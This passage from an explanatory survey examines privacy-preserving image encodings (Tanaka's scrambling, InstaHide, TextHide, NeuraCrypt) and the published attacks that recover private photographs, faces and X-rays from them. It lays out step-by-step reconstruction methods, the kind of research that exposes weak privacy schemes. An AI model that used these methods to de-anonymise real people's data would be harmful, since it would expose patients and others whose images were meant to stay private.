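Sirichotedumrong and colleagues had defended their pixel-wise scheme on the grounds that it has more possible keys than Tanaka's. Their scheme has $48^n$ keys for an image of $n$ pixels, or about $10^{15{,}494}$ for a 96×96 image, while Tanaka's has $96! \cdot 2^{96}$, or about $8 \times 10^{178}$.

Nobody could try that many keys, but Chang and Case don't have to, because they settle one pixel at a time. Each pixel takes at most 48 comparisons, or about 442,000 for all 9,216 pixels in the image. A large key space only stops an attacker who must guess the entire key before learning whether any of it is right.

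Sirichotedumrong and Kiya ran the simpler attack on their own scheme and compared it with two kinds of trained network. They measured the structural similarity between the recovered and original images, which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones.

| Encoding | Flipping values above or below 127 | Network trained on matched pairs | Network trained without matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
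| Tanaka, shared key | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Pixel-wise, shared key | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Pixel-wise, fresh keys | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Using a fresh key for every image made almost no difference to the first attack (0.4628 instead of 0.4646). The attack in the last column is more serious for Tanaka's scheme, for which Chang and Case had found no attack that used encodings alone. The attacker trains one network to decode images and a second to tell the decoded images from ordinary photographs. The first network improves until the second can no longer tell them apart. The attacker needs many encodings, which the server has, and some unrelated photographs of a similar kind.

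Structural similarity is a rough guide, and the evaluation also relied on looking at the results. It classed the shared-key pixel-wise scheme as broken with a score of 0.17, but classed another encoder as robust even though it scored 0.31 against the network trained on pairs.

The encoder with the 0.31 figure has no secret key. Ito, Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Image Transformation Network for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks and Its Security Evaluation*, trained it to keep a classifier accurate while making the image's features as different as possible from the original's. The encoder is public, so an attacker can make any number of matched pairs of plain and encoded images. Ito and colleagues trained an inverse network on such pairs, and it recovered almost nothing recognisable from 10,000 test images. This is limited evidence that other inverse networks would fail. Accuracy on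 CIFAR-10 was 91.7%, slightly above the 91.2% for plain images, but it fell to 39.9% when training put too much weight on disguising the images. The method can't protect training data, because its classifier must first learn from plain images.

The pixel-wise results suggest that what lets a classifier learn from scrambled images also helps an attacker. If all images share a key, a classifier can learn to compensate for it, and so can an attacker with similar data. If every image has a new key, the classifier has to rely on features that remain under all keys, which an attacker can read without knowing any key. Chang and Case suspected "an intrinsic trade-off between security and performance".

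### Shuffling the blocks as well

Tanaka's next scheme, published with Madono and others in *Block-wise Scrambled Image Recognition Using Adaptation Network* (2020), cuts a 32×32 image into 64 blocks, shuffles the blocks themselves, and then shuffles the pixels in each block with a different key. This destroys the large shapes that a decoder could otherwise use. In *SIA-GAN* (2021), the same group trained a network on pairs of scrambled and original images to invert the scrambling, but it could not recover images whose blocks had been shuffled.

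That result holds for one kind of attack. If the owner reuses the keys, the encoder is still a fixed rearrangement of 6,144 small numbers, some of them reversed. An attacker who could choose four images to encode could give each number a distinct pattern across them, since there are $16^4/2 = 32{,}768$ distinguishable patterns and only 6,144 numbers. *Privacy-Preserving Image Classification Using ConvMixer with Adaptive Permutation Matrix* (2022), which proposes another block-wise scheme, says that Tanaka's original and the pixel-wise encoder are "not robust enough against ciphertext-only attacks". It presents the extended version as a way to enhance security, but says it still reduces accuracy and can't handle large images.

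An attacker can also try to learn what sort of person is in an image without recovering the exact image. MaungMaung and Kiya (2023), in *Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, did this to a scheme that shuffles, rotates and colour-flips blocks large enough for JPEG compression. They noticed that CLIP, a network that turns pictures into embeddings, gives nearly the same embedding to one image encoded under two different keys, with a similarity often above 0.9. The attacker can therefore encode a collection of faces under random keys of their own, train an image generator to produce a face from each encoding, and use it on the victim's encodings. The number of possible keys doesn't matter because the attacker never looks for the victim's key.

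The generated faces often had the right skin colour, gender, beard or glasses. A program that checks for 40 facial attributes was right 80.5% of the time on these faces and 91.7% of the time on the original photographs. Some of the 80.5% is easy to achieve, because attributes such as baldness are rare and guessing that a face lacks them is usually right. Against the extended Tanaka scheme with 16×16 blocks, the attack produced little more than an average face.

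In *GAN-Invert*, Kashyap and Ali (2026) trained a generator on matched pairs for ten ways of protecting faces and report accurate reconstructions from all of them. One of the ten, VisualMixer, shuffles pixels over wide windows in smooth areas and narrow windows in detailed ones. They also cite an earlier attack that found recoverable content in Tanaka's encodings and in the JPEG-compatible kind. They argue that any transformation can be inverted if it stays close enough to the original to be useful. This argument applies better to disguised faces than to Tanaka's noise-like encodings, which look nothing like a face.

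### Encoders matched to vision transformers

The newest schemes suit a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches, multiplies each by a matrix and adds a vector that marks its position. If the encoder's blocks are the same size as the patches, the network can absorb the scrambling almost completely. *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* (2026) multiplies every patch by one secret matrix. Changing the network's own matrix to match can cancel the secret one exactly, at no cost in accuracy. But the encoding is linear, so enough known patches reveal the secret matrix by ordinary algebra. A 16×16 colour patch has 768 values, and 768 independent patches would do. Four known images of 224×224 pixels contain 784 patches. (NeuraCrypt's secret network is nonlinear, which blocks this particular calculation.)

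*Learnable Image Encryption Without Key Management for Privacy-Preserving Vision Transformer* (Hirose, Imaizumi and Kiya, 2025) returned to fresh keys. Its encoder shuffles the 196 blocks of an image with a key $K_b$ that all clients and the model's creator share. It then divides the blocks into sub-blocks and shuffles the pixels and colours in each with keys that are new for every image. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was over 90%, and smaller sub-blocks gave higher accuracy. The paper reports an improvement of 82% over a model trained under one key and queried with fresh ones. If that means percentage points, the older model's accuracy was close to chance.

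They again argue for security first from the number of keys, which exceeds $2^{256}$ even if $K_b$ leaks. They assume the attacker sees only encodings, and argue that knowing some original images wouldn't help, because each image has its own key. In their tests, a program that tries to reassemble shuffled pixels like a jigsaw puzzle also failed.

However, $K_b$ is the same for every image, and one known original is normally enough to find it, since shuffling a block doesn't change which values it contains. The server may not need an original image at all. The creator rearranges the transformer's position vectors with $K_b$ and then trains the model in the cloud. Because the starting model was public, the server can find $K_b$ by comparing the rearranged vectors with the published ones.

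Shuffling the pixels and colours in a sub-block doesn't change their average, even with fresh keys. Once the blocks are back in order, an attacker can therefore average each 8×8 sub-block of a 224×224 image to get an exact 28×28 greyscale miniature without knowing the remaining keys. The CIFAR-10 photographs were only 32×32 before Hirose and colleagues enlarged them for the transformer, so the miniature is nearly as sharp as the original. Sub-blocks of 16×16 would reduce it to 14×14, but would also lower accuracy somewhat.

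## How did InstaHide mix images, and how were they recovered?

InstaHide also draws a fresh key for every image, but it blends the image with several others before scrambling it. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) designed it for data owners, such as hospitals, that want to train a network jointly on their images. It adds less than 5% to training time. The designers published a set of encoded images as a challenge, and Carlini and colleagues recovered all the originals within weeks.

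### Blending and flipping

InstaHide treats an image as a list of $d$ numbers centred on zero, so that dark pixels are negative and bright ones positive. The stronger of its two versions blends $k$ images. Two of them, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are private, and the other $k-2$ come from a large public collection such as ImageNet:

$$\tilde{x} = \sigma \circ \left(\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \lambda_3 p_1 + \dots + \lambda_k p_{k-2}\right)$$

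The weights $\lambda$ are random and add up to 1. In the experiments, no weight exceeds 0.65, and the two private images have a combined weight of at least 0.3. The mask $\sigma$ is a list of $d$ coin tosses, each $+1$ or $-1$, and $\circ$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The owner blends the labels of the two private images with the same weights, $\tilde{y} = \lambda_1 y_1 + \lambda_2 y_2$, and ignores the public images, which have no labels.

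For a single pixel and $k = 4$, the calculation might look like this:

| Image | Pixel value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cat | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Private truck | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.06 |
| First public image | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Second public image | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.08 |

The products add up to 0.20. If the coin toss gives $-1$, the owner publishes −0.20, with the label "0.4 cat, 0.3 truck".

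The owner re-encodes the whole dataset in every epoch (one pass through the training data), with new partners, weights and masks. After 50 epochs, a dataset of 100 images has produced 5,000 encodings. Each encoding contains two private images, so each private image is in 100 of them.

Networks cope well with blends. Developers already train on blended images and labels, a technique called Mixup, because it often improves accuracy. The sign flips do some harm. On CIFAR-10, accuracy still stays far above what Huang and colleagues quote for training with differential privacy, though on MNIST it is slightly lower:

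| Training method | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99.5% | 94.8% | 77.9% |
| InstaHide, $k=4$ | 97.8% | 90.7% | 73.2% |
| InstaHide, $k=6$ | 97.3% | 89.8% | 71.9% |
| Differential privacy | 98.1% | 72.0% | not given |

To classify a new image, the owner normally encodes it about ten times and averages the network's predictions. The InstaHide networks in the table classified plain images instead. This works for small images but not for ImageNet, where a network trained with the other version of InstaHide (all $k$ images private) was 72.6% accurate on encoded images and 1.4% accurate on plain ones.

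### What the sign flips hide

The sign flips imitate instance hiding, a cryptographic idea from 1987. A client who wants a powerful computer to work out $f(x)$ without learning $x$ asks for $f(x+r)$ instead, where $r$ is random and the client already knows $f(r)$. If $f$ is linear, subtracting $f(r)$ gives $f(x)$. When $x$ and $r$ consist of zeros and ones and addition wraps around, $x+r$ reveals nothing about $x$. Huang and colleagues point out that sign flips combine the same way as these additions.

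But a sign flip leaves the size of a number unchanged. Anyone who sees −0.20 knows that the blended value was either 0.20 or −0.20, and they would know the same from its absolute value. The pixel-wise encoder of Sirichotedumrong and colleagues had the same weakness, since replacing $v$ with $255 - v$ flips the sign of the pixel value measured from the middle of the scale. Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, demonstrates the weakness with a photograph of a cat. The photograph looks like noise after random sign flips, but its absolute values still clearly show the cat.

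Losing the signs makes it harder to identify the images in a blend. Huang and colleagues showed that Mixup alone, which keeps the signs, is insecure. Their attack uses inner products (the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of two images). If every image has length 1, the inner product of two unrelated images is close to 0, while the inner product of a blend and one of its ingredients is close to that ingredient's weight. For $k=4$ and a 32×32 colour image, they estimate roughly 0.04 for an unrelated image and 0.24 for an ingredient. An attacker can therefore check public images one at a time, which takes about $Nk$ steps for a collection of $N$ images instead of the $N^{k-1}$ needed to try every combination.

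Random sign flips defeat this test because positive and negative terms cancel. Mark Braverman suggested comparing squared pixel values, since squaring removes the sign. Huang and colleagues found that on real images this comparison narrowed the search only slightly for $k=4$ and hardly at all for $k=6$.

### The hardness argument

Huang and colleagues argued for InstaHide's security in two steps. First, an eavesdropper on the training sees only what could be computed from the encodings, so the training leaks no more than the encodings do. Second, recovering an image from its encoding should be hard, because the obvious attack requires either finding the right $k-2$ of the $N$ public images or guessing the mask. With $N$ about $10^7$, there are about $10^{14}$ combinations of public images for $k=4$ and $10^{28}$ for $k=6$. The mask has $2^d$ possibilities, which is far more.

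To suggest that no attack does much better, the InstaHide paper compared the search to a known problem, $k$-vector subset sum, in which one is given $N$ vectors and the sum of $k$ of them and must find which $k$ were added. An appendix offers two conjectures to support the claim that this problem is hard.

One is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The hypothesis states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. If this is true, a 2011 theorem implies that the vector problem, in a version with wrap-around arithmetic, takes at least $\min\{2^{\Omega(d)}, N^{\Omega(k)}\}$ steps, where $\Omega(k)$ stands for some unspecified constant times $k$. That constant could be tiny, so the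 theorem never justified a concrete figure such as $10^{14}$.

The other conjecture is about $k$-SUM, which asks whether $k$ of $N$ given integers add up to zero. A faster method than trying every combination is to list the sums of half as many integers and look for two that cancel, which takes about $N^{\lceil k/2 \rceil}$ steps. According to the conjecture, no algorithm improves this exponent for any $k$. Even if this were true, it would support only $10^{14}$ steps for finding four public images, not $10^{28}$, and only $10^7$ for finding two.

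### Both conjectures turned out to be false

In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It solves 3-SAT in $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, apart from a polynomial factor, which is fewer than $2^{cn}$ for every $c > 0$ when $n is large enough. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation.

The $k$-SUM conjecture was refuted in the same month. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's model Claude, that solves the case $k=3$ in $O(N^{1.9992})$ steps instead of about $N^2$. This one case refutes the conjecture as InstaHide's appendix states it. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) then refuted it for every odd $k$. That result does not cover even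 numbers, such as the four public images in an encoding with $k=6$.

InstaHide's appendix has therefore lost its theoretical support, but this doesn't make the vector problem easy. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), notes that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up Subset Sum, which $k$-SUM derives from. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), suggests weaker replacements, for example that 3SUM needs about $N^{1.5}$ steps. A new hardness argument could start from one of these, but its conclusions would be weaker.

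The refutations also don't help anyone attack real encodings. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer. For ten million numbers, reducing $N^2$ to $N^{1.9992}$ saves about 1% of the steps, even if the new algorithm has no extra overhead.

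The hardness argument had already failed in 2020 because it concerned worst-case vectors, whereas real images have a lot of structure. Carlini calls such results spurious theorems, because they show only that some dataset would be hard to recover. The argument also assumed an attacker who has one encoding and wants to find the public images in it. Carlini and colleagues used many encodings and never looked for the public images.

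### Finding encodings that share an image

Huang and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker knows which encodings contain the same private image. They encoded 50 images 50 times each with $k=6$, used a trained network to restore some of the signs, and averaged the encodings of each image. This recovered vague versions of images with flat areas or strong contrast. They thought the attack was realistic only for very small datasets, because they conjectured that an attacker could not tell which encodings contained the same image.

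Their evidence was that a few statistics, such as the values of individual pixels, had similar distributions for different images. They called these distributions "indistinguishable", but Carlini objected that this evidence falls far short of showing what cryptographers mean by the word.

Carlini and colleagues trained a network to predict whether two encodings share a private image. The mask and the choice of partners, which InstaHide's designers call a one-time key, are fresh randomness. Anyone can run the encoder, so the attackers could make as many training examples as they liked from public images. They took absolute values throughout, which cancels the flips. The network was right for 91% of new pairs.

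A single wrong answer in eleven would spoil many reconstructions if the attacker relied on individual pairs, so the next steps combine the evidence from many:

1. The attacker scores every pair. For 5,000 encodings this is 25 million comparisons, which took ten minutes.
2. Starting from each encoding, the attacker builds a group by repeatedly adding the encoding most similar to those already in it. Suppose the first blends a cat with a truck and the second blends the same cat with a ship. A third that resembles both almost certainly contains the cat, since few encodings would happen to blend that truck with that ship. The group therefore soon centres on one image.
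3. Many of the 5,000 groups centre on the same image. A clustering algorithm sorts them into 100 clusters, and the attacker keeps one group from each.
4. A second network compares each encoding with four members of a group at once. It was right 96% of the time, which cuts the errors by more than half.
5. A minimum-cost flow algorithm makes the final assignment. It finds the best match to the scores in which every encoding has exactly two private images and every private image has its fixed number of encodings.

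The last step can correct the networks' mistakes. If 103 encodings seem to contain the cat but only 100 can be assigned to it, the algorithm tends to move the three least convincing to other images.

### Solving for the pixels

The attacker now knows which private images are in each encoding but still needs their weights. InstaHide publishes them in the labels. A label of "0.4 cat, 0.3 truck" gives both weights directly. If the two images have the same class, the label gives only the sum of their weights, and the attacker splits it equally.

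Averaging the absolute values of all encodings that contain an image already produces a recognisable but noisy picture. For a better one, the attacker solves for all private images together. Take one pixel position, and let $a_j$ be its value in private image $j$. An encoding of images $j$ and $l$ with the published value $e$ gives the equation

$$\left|\lambda_1 a_j + \lambda_2 a_l + r\right| = |e|,$$

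where $r$ is the unknown contribution of the public images. In the challenge there are 5,000 such equations for 100 private values. The unknown $r$ in each equation makes an exact solution impossible, so the attacker looks for the private values that need the smallest public contributions, measured by the sum of $r^2$.

In the example above, the private images contributed 0.18 to the pixel and the public ones 0.02. Suppose the attacker's current guess puts the private contribution at 0.15. The published value was −0.20, so the blend was either 0.20 or −0.20, and $r$ must be 0.05 or −0.35. The attacker takes 0.05, the smaller in size. Gradient descent then adjusts the guesses in small steps to reduce the total. (The paper's printed formula takes absolute values of the private images before blending them, but its description of two candidates for $r$ fits only if they come afterwards.)

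Finally, a network with 73 parameters corrects the colours. The attackers trained it by running the whole attack on their own images and comparing the results with the originals.

### The challenge and the random seed

The designers' challenge consisted of 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, made with $k=6$, their strongest setting. The attack recovered all 100 images in less than an hour once the first network was ready. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these are "high-fidelity recoveries". In further tests on 100 images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack was similarly successful and took about two hours on a graphics processor plus two hours on an ordinary processor. Carlini puts the total at about 12 hours of graphics processing, which would cost less than $20 to rent.

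The challenge did not include the original images, so Carlini and colleagues exploited a programming mistake to check their results. InstaHide's code drew its random numbers from a standard generator that isn't meant for security and has only $2^{32}$ possible seeds. Testing a seed takes about 0.1 milliseconds, so trying all of them took 120 processor-hours, or a little over an hour on 100 cores.

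The right seed reproduces every random choice, including the masks, so the attackers could restore the signs and reconstruct the images more accurately. If they also had the public images, they could recover the private ones exactly, as they confirmed on CIFAR-10. The owner could have prevented this by using a secure generator. Publishing absolute values would also have stopped the attackers from restoring the signs, by discarding them permanently.

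### Why mixing more images didn't help

The designers expected a larger $k$ to improve security and somewhat reduce accuracy. Carlini and colleagues argue that the main attack works better as $k$ grows and would still succeed for $k > 100$. This attack treats the public images as noise, whereas a larger $k$ would improve security if the attacker had to identify them.

The private images keep a combined weight of at least 0.3, because otherwise the network would learn too little from them, so the public images share at most 0.7. If the public images are unrelated and have equal weights, the standard deviation of their weighted sum is at most $0.7/\sqrt{k-2}$ times that of a single image, which is 0.35 for $k=6$ and 0.07 for $k=102$. The public images therefore cancel out more as their number grows. Carlini and colleagues report no measurements for such large $k$, but the reasoning holds as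 long as the private weights don't shrink.

An owner could instead publish fewer encodings. For the extreme case of one encoding per image, Carlini and colleagues developed a different attack. The attacker must know what sort of images the private and public collections contain, and must have the public images themselves. The attacker first trains a network to restore the signs of blended images, then finds the public image most similar to the result and subtracts it with a guessed weight of $1/k$. The search and subtraction are repeated until only the private image remains.

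The test used $k=4$, blending each of 100 CIFAR-10 images with three from a "public" set of 9,900. The attack found all three public images in 69% of cases and at least two in 85%. When it restored the signs and found all three, it recovered the private image almost perfectly.

This test was easier than one with the designers' recommended settings, which use a far larger public collection and random crops of its pictures. In the designers' experiment with $k=6$, a similar network corrected only half of the flipped signs, leaving a quarter of all pixels wrong. With random crops from 10,000 ImageNet pictures, the attacker's 100 best candidates included any correct public image only about 5% of the time. A single encoding with these settings may well resist both attacks, but nobody has proved this.

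### The designers' response and the Bell Labs Prize

Huang and colleagues replied that the attack on the challenge might not carry over to realistic uses. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of private images, which is a minor problem for 100 images but a serious one for 50,000. The matching network's errors would also become a problem. With 50,000 images and 50 epochs, about 200 of the 2.5 million encodings share an image with any given one. A network that wrongly matched 1% of the others would add about 25,000 false matches. So the published attack probably wouldn't work on a dataset of that size without improvements. However, a hospital's dataset of a hundred scans of a rare disease would be about as vulnerable as the challenge dataset.

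They also pointed out that in federated learning, where each owner trains locally and shares only updates to the model, an attacker doesn't see the encodings and would first have to recover them from the updates. That is a real obstacle, but the first half of the security argument no longer helps, since it was only that the updates leak no more than the encodings. In the original proposal, owners with weak computers could also send their encodings straight to the server.

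The designers defended two further uses. An owner could train a model on public images first and then need only ten epochs on private ones. This gave 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and would leave an attacker with a fifth as many encodings. Or an owner could use InstaHide only for predictions and encode each image once, but would then have to give up InstaHide's default of averaging the predictions for about ten encodings of the same image.

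In December 2020, about a month after the attack became public, InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize. Carlini called the award "a grave error". The main objection was that the designers had never defined the privacy they claimed, so nobody could refute the claim until they released the challenge, four months after they first presented the scheme. After the attack, they wrote that they had never intended InstaHide to be as strong as RSA, a widely used cipher. Carlini replied that they had not mentioned this in the paper, and that nobody should aim for partial security when designing a security scheme.

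Carlini had also criticised the designers for not withdrawing from the competition, but later corrected this, writing that they had told the prize committee about the attack and the committee had made the award anyway. According to Carlini, the presenter at the ceremony admitted to not understanding how InstaHide was secure but said that "it works nonetheless". In the post, Carlini praises the first author's experiments and code, but criticises the idea and the lack of a precise claim.

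### Recovery in theory, and the version for text

The equations with absolute values resemble phase retrieval, a problem from optics in which a detector measures a wave's strength but not its phase. The standard task is to find $x$ from $|\Phi x|$ when $\Phi$ is known. In InstaHide, $x$ would be the list of weights and $\Phi$ the collection of all private and public images, so the attacker knows only part of $\Phi$. Huang and colleagues had concluded that classical phase retrieval methods would fail.

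In *On InstaHide, Phase Retrieval, and Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2021), Chen, Li and colleagues, including InstaHide co-author Zhao Song, proved that an efficient algorithm can recover private images from the encodings and the public images if all images are random vectors with independent, normally distributed entries. If each encoding mixes two of $n$ private images, the number of encodings needed grows as $n^{4/3}$. Real photographs don't satisfy the independence assumption, since neighbouring pixels are similar. But the theorem shows that blending and sign flips don't make recovery hard in general, even for images without the structure that a trained network can exploit.

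InstaHide's designers also adapted the scheme to text in TextHide (2020). Words can't be averaged like pixels, so TextHide uses a language model such as BERT to turn each sentence into a vector. It then blends the vectors of several sentences and flips signs with a mask from a fixed pool. This reduced accuracy by an average of 1.9% on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Taking absolute values cancels the masks here too, and because masks are reused, some encodings have matching sign flips. In *Reconstruction Attack on Instance Encoding for Language Understanding*, Xie and Hong (2021) recovered private training text from TextHide encodings in experiments on two common sentence-classification datasets.

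## Does a secret random neural network protect published data?

InstaHide's encoder had no lasting secret, so the attackers could run it on their own images and train networks to undo it. NeuraCrypt, the scheme from the hospital example, uses a lasting secret, a neural network whose random weights only the hospital knows. An attacker can't run that network but can generate other random networks of the same design, which turned out to be nearly as useful.

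Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas proposed a similar encoder, DAUnTLeSS, earlier in 2021. It uses a random network and also blends samples. According to Yala and colleagues, its analysis found that an attacker who has originals and their encodings can easily undo the encoding of simple images such as handwritten digits, but has more trouble with complex ones. In a follow-up, Xiao and Devadas (2021) had each owner transform the labels too. The strong guarantee for DAUnTLeSS assumes normally distributed data, and X-rays are not normally distributed. In a later test on X-rays, an attacker needed only one guess to match an encoding to its original. Xiao and Devadas have since worked on a broader approach that limits how far a release can change an attacker's beliefs (*PAC Privacy and Black-Box Privatization*, 2025).

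### How NeuraCrypt encodes a scan

NeuraCrypt processes a scan of 256×256 pixels in four steps:

1. It cuts the scan into 256 patches of 16×16 pixels.
2. It runs each patch separately through the same secret network. Each layer multiplies its input by a random matrix and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. A patch comes out as 2,048 numbers.
3. It adds a position code, which is a secret random vector for each of the 256 positions, and applies one more random layer.
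4. It shuffles the 256 vectors into a new random order for every scan.

The weights and position codes are the key, and the hospital uses the same key for the whole dataset. The encoding contains 524,288 numbers, eight times as many as the scan has pixels, so it is large enough to hold all the information in the scan.

Vision transformers work well on such encodings because NeuraCrypt's steps resemble a transformer's first steps, with random numbers in place of learned ones, and because transformers can process the patches in any order. Yala and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to detect five conditions in two public collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random diseased scan a higher score than a random healthy one, which is 50% for guessing.

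| Training data | AUC, original scans | AUC, encoded scans |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 80% | 80% |
| CheXpert | 77% | 79% |
| Both, with one key | 82% | 83% |
| Both, with a key each | not applicable | 82% |

The last row means that two hospitals can contribute to a joint model without sharing a key, because the labels help the network relate one set of encodings to the other. Carlini and colleagues point out that an outsider with a small dataset can exploit this too, by encoding it under their own key, adding it to the hospitals' published encodings and training a better model than their own data would support.

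### The ideal scheme

Yala and colleagues based NeuraCrypt on an imaginary encoder that is perfectly private. It starts from a list of every possible scan with its correct diagnosis. Its secret key is a random one-to-one substitution that replaces each scan with another with the same diagnosis.

Suppose only four scans are possible, with 1 and 2 showing disease and 3 and 4 healthy. The key either swaps 1 and 2 or leaves them alone, and independently does the same for 3 and 4, which makes four equally likely keys. A hospital that holds scans 1 and 3 might publish "2, diseased" and "3, healthy". The attacker can tell from the labels that the hospital has one diseased scan and one healthy one, so its dataset must be {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} or {2,4}. For each of these datasets, exactly one key produces what the hospital published. The encodings therefore give no reason to prefer any of the four.

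The general proof counts keys in the same way. If a class contains $N$ possible scans and the hospital has $n$ of them, then $n!\,(N-n)!$ substitutions turn any given set of $n$ scans into the published set. This number is the same for every candidate set, so

$$\Pr[\text{dataset} \mid \text{encodings and labels}] = \Pr[\text{dataset} \mid \text{labels}].$$

In effect, the hospital publishes other people's scans instead of its own patients', so even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns nothing beyond the labels. The encodings are still as good for training as the originals because they are genuine scans with correct diagnoses.

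Carlini and colleagues define two versions of the distinguishing game for keyed encoders. In a no-instance attack, the attacker sees only the one encoding, made under a random key. In a chosen-instance attack, the attacker can also request encodings of any other inputs under the same key. The ideal scheme gives the attacker zero advantage in both games. Even with the encodings of all other scans, the attacker still has two scans and two possible encodings, and either pairing is equally likely.

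But no hospital has a list of every possible scan with its diagnosis. Yala and colleagues therefore tried to approximate the ideal by stacking layers. They proved that applying a second random encoder to the output of a first can't make the result less private than either alone. This result is weak because the second encoder may add no privacy. For example, two linear layers in a row amount to a single linear layer. They state that their guarantee for the ideal scheme doesn't extend to the real network, whose privacy "must be tested empirically".

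In their main test, the attacker had all the original scans and all the encodings, but not the pairing between them. The attacker adjusted a network of the same design until its encodings had roughly the same distribution as the hospital's. This worked on a linear encoder, where the network's error in predicting encodings was 0.43 times that of always guessing the average encoding. For NeuraCrypt, the error was 4.4 times that of guessing the average with seven layers and 8.0 times with two. The NeuraCrypt results mostly show that the attack was poor, because any attacker could have done better by ignoring the scans. In another test, a network trained on matched pairs of scans and encodings reduced the error to 0.25, and the paper concluded that NeuraCrypt "cannot defend against plaintext attacks".

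### From a weak clue to a complete match

The NeuraCrypt challenge with matching datasets also gave attackers the originals and the encodings in scrambled order. Carlini and colleagues solved it by strengthening a weak statistical clue in stages.

The clue comes from the moments of a patch, which are its average pixel value and the averages of the squared, cubed and higher powers of the deviations from it. Multiplying a patch by a random matrix tends to give more widely spread numbers if the patch has larger values, whatever the matrix is. Some of this pattern survives several layers. The attackers generated many random encoders, encoded patches with them, and trained two networks to compare the moments of an original patch with those of an encoded one. Because every example could come from a different encoder, the networks had to learn signs that hold for any key. The rest of the attack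 runs as follows:

1. To compare a whole scan with a whole encoding, the attacker scores all pairs of original and encoded patches and uses a standard matching algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing. A good total score suggests that the encoding came from that scan. There is no need to try all the possible shuffles.
2. The attacker does this for every scan and every encoding, about 214 million comparisons for the challenge, and runs the matching algorithm again to pair scans with encodings. Most of these pairs are wrong. Among 10,000 scans, even a test with 99% accuracy produces about 100 false matches for every true one.
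3. The position codes reveal the shuffles. Two encoded patches from the same position in different scans both contain that position's code, so their inner product tends to be large. For different positions it is close to zero. The attacker picks one encoding as a reference and rearranges all others to match its order.
4. All encodings are now in the same order, but the attacker doesn't know which place in that order is, say, the top left corner. A single rearrangement of the 256 positions solves this for the entire dataset. The attacker looks for the one that best fits all the pairs from step 2. The wrong pairs add noise that largely cancels out, while the few correct ones all favour the same answer.
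5. With the positions known, the attacker can compare each patch directly with its counterpart, which gives a much better matching of scans to encodings. Repeating steps 4 and 5 improves it further.
6. The attacker trains a copy of the secret network on the matched pairs. Each pair supplies half a million output values, so about 60 correct pairs are enough to determine some 30 million weights, and training tolerates many wrong ones. Finally, the attacker encodes every original with the copy and looks for the closest published encoding.

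Carlini and colleagues describe how the success rate grew:

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether two patches belong together | 70% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Deciding whether a scan and an encoding belong together | 98% |
| First matching of the dataset | 2% |
| Matching after undoing the shuffles | 50% |
| Final matching | 100% |

The attack matched all 14,643 images in the challenge in under six hours on one machine. It also matched 10,000 ImageNet photographs perfectly when the secret network had 15 layers, so extra depth didn't prevent the attack.

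The copy of the network may be more useful to an attacker than the matches, because a hospital must keep encoding new patients' scans with the same key to use the classifiers that outsiders build. Yala and colleagues themselves assume that anyone who obtained the network could easily invert it and recover the original images.

### An ideal encoder must already know the diagnosis

A better random network might avoid these leaks, so Carlini and colleagues also asked whether any practical encoder could come close to the ideal scheme. They considered encoders with two of its properties. First, over random keys, all scans with the same diagnosis must have the same distribution of encodings. Second, each encoding must itself be a possible scan with the right diagnosis.

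Anyone who can run such an encoder needs only two labelled scans, one diseased and one healthy, to build a nearly perfect diagnostic program:

1. Encode both scans many times, each time with a new key. The encodings of one diseased scan are distributed exactly like those of many different diseased patients, so they make an equally good training set.
2. Train a classifier on these encodings. It only has to do slightly better than chance on both classes.
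3. To diagnose a new patient, encode the scan under many new keys, classify each encoding and take a majority vote. If each answer is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 answers is right about 98% of the time, and more keys can make it as reliable as desired.

The encoder must therefore have already contained the diagnosis rule. The proof resembles the earlier one for unkeyed encoders with a single task, but uses new keys instead of fresh randomness. Carlini and colleagues add that the proof also works, with slightly lower accuracy, for encoders that have the two properties only approximately.

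NeuraCrypt's creators replied that other ideal encoders might exist, and that showing their approach to be "fundamentally broken" would require an impossibility proof for neural networks. Carlini and colleagues answered that their theorem was that proof. The theorem rules out the ideal encoder that was supposed to justify NeuraCrypt. But the vote depends on one classifier working under every key, which it can do for the ideal encoder because each encoding is an ordinary scan with the right diagnosis. NeuraCrypt's encodings aren't scans, and a classifier for one key isn't expected to work for an unseen key. So the theorem doesn't show that every secret random network must fail.

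### Did the attackers have too much help?

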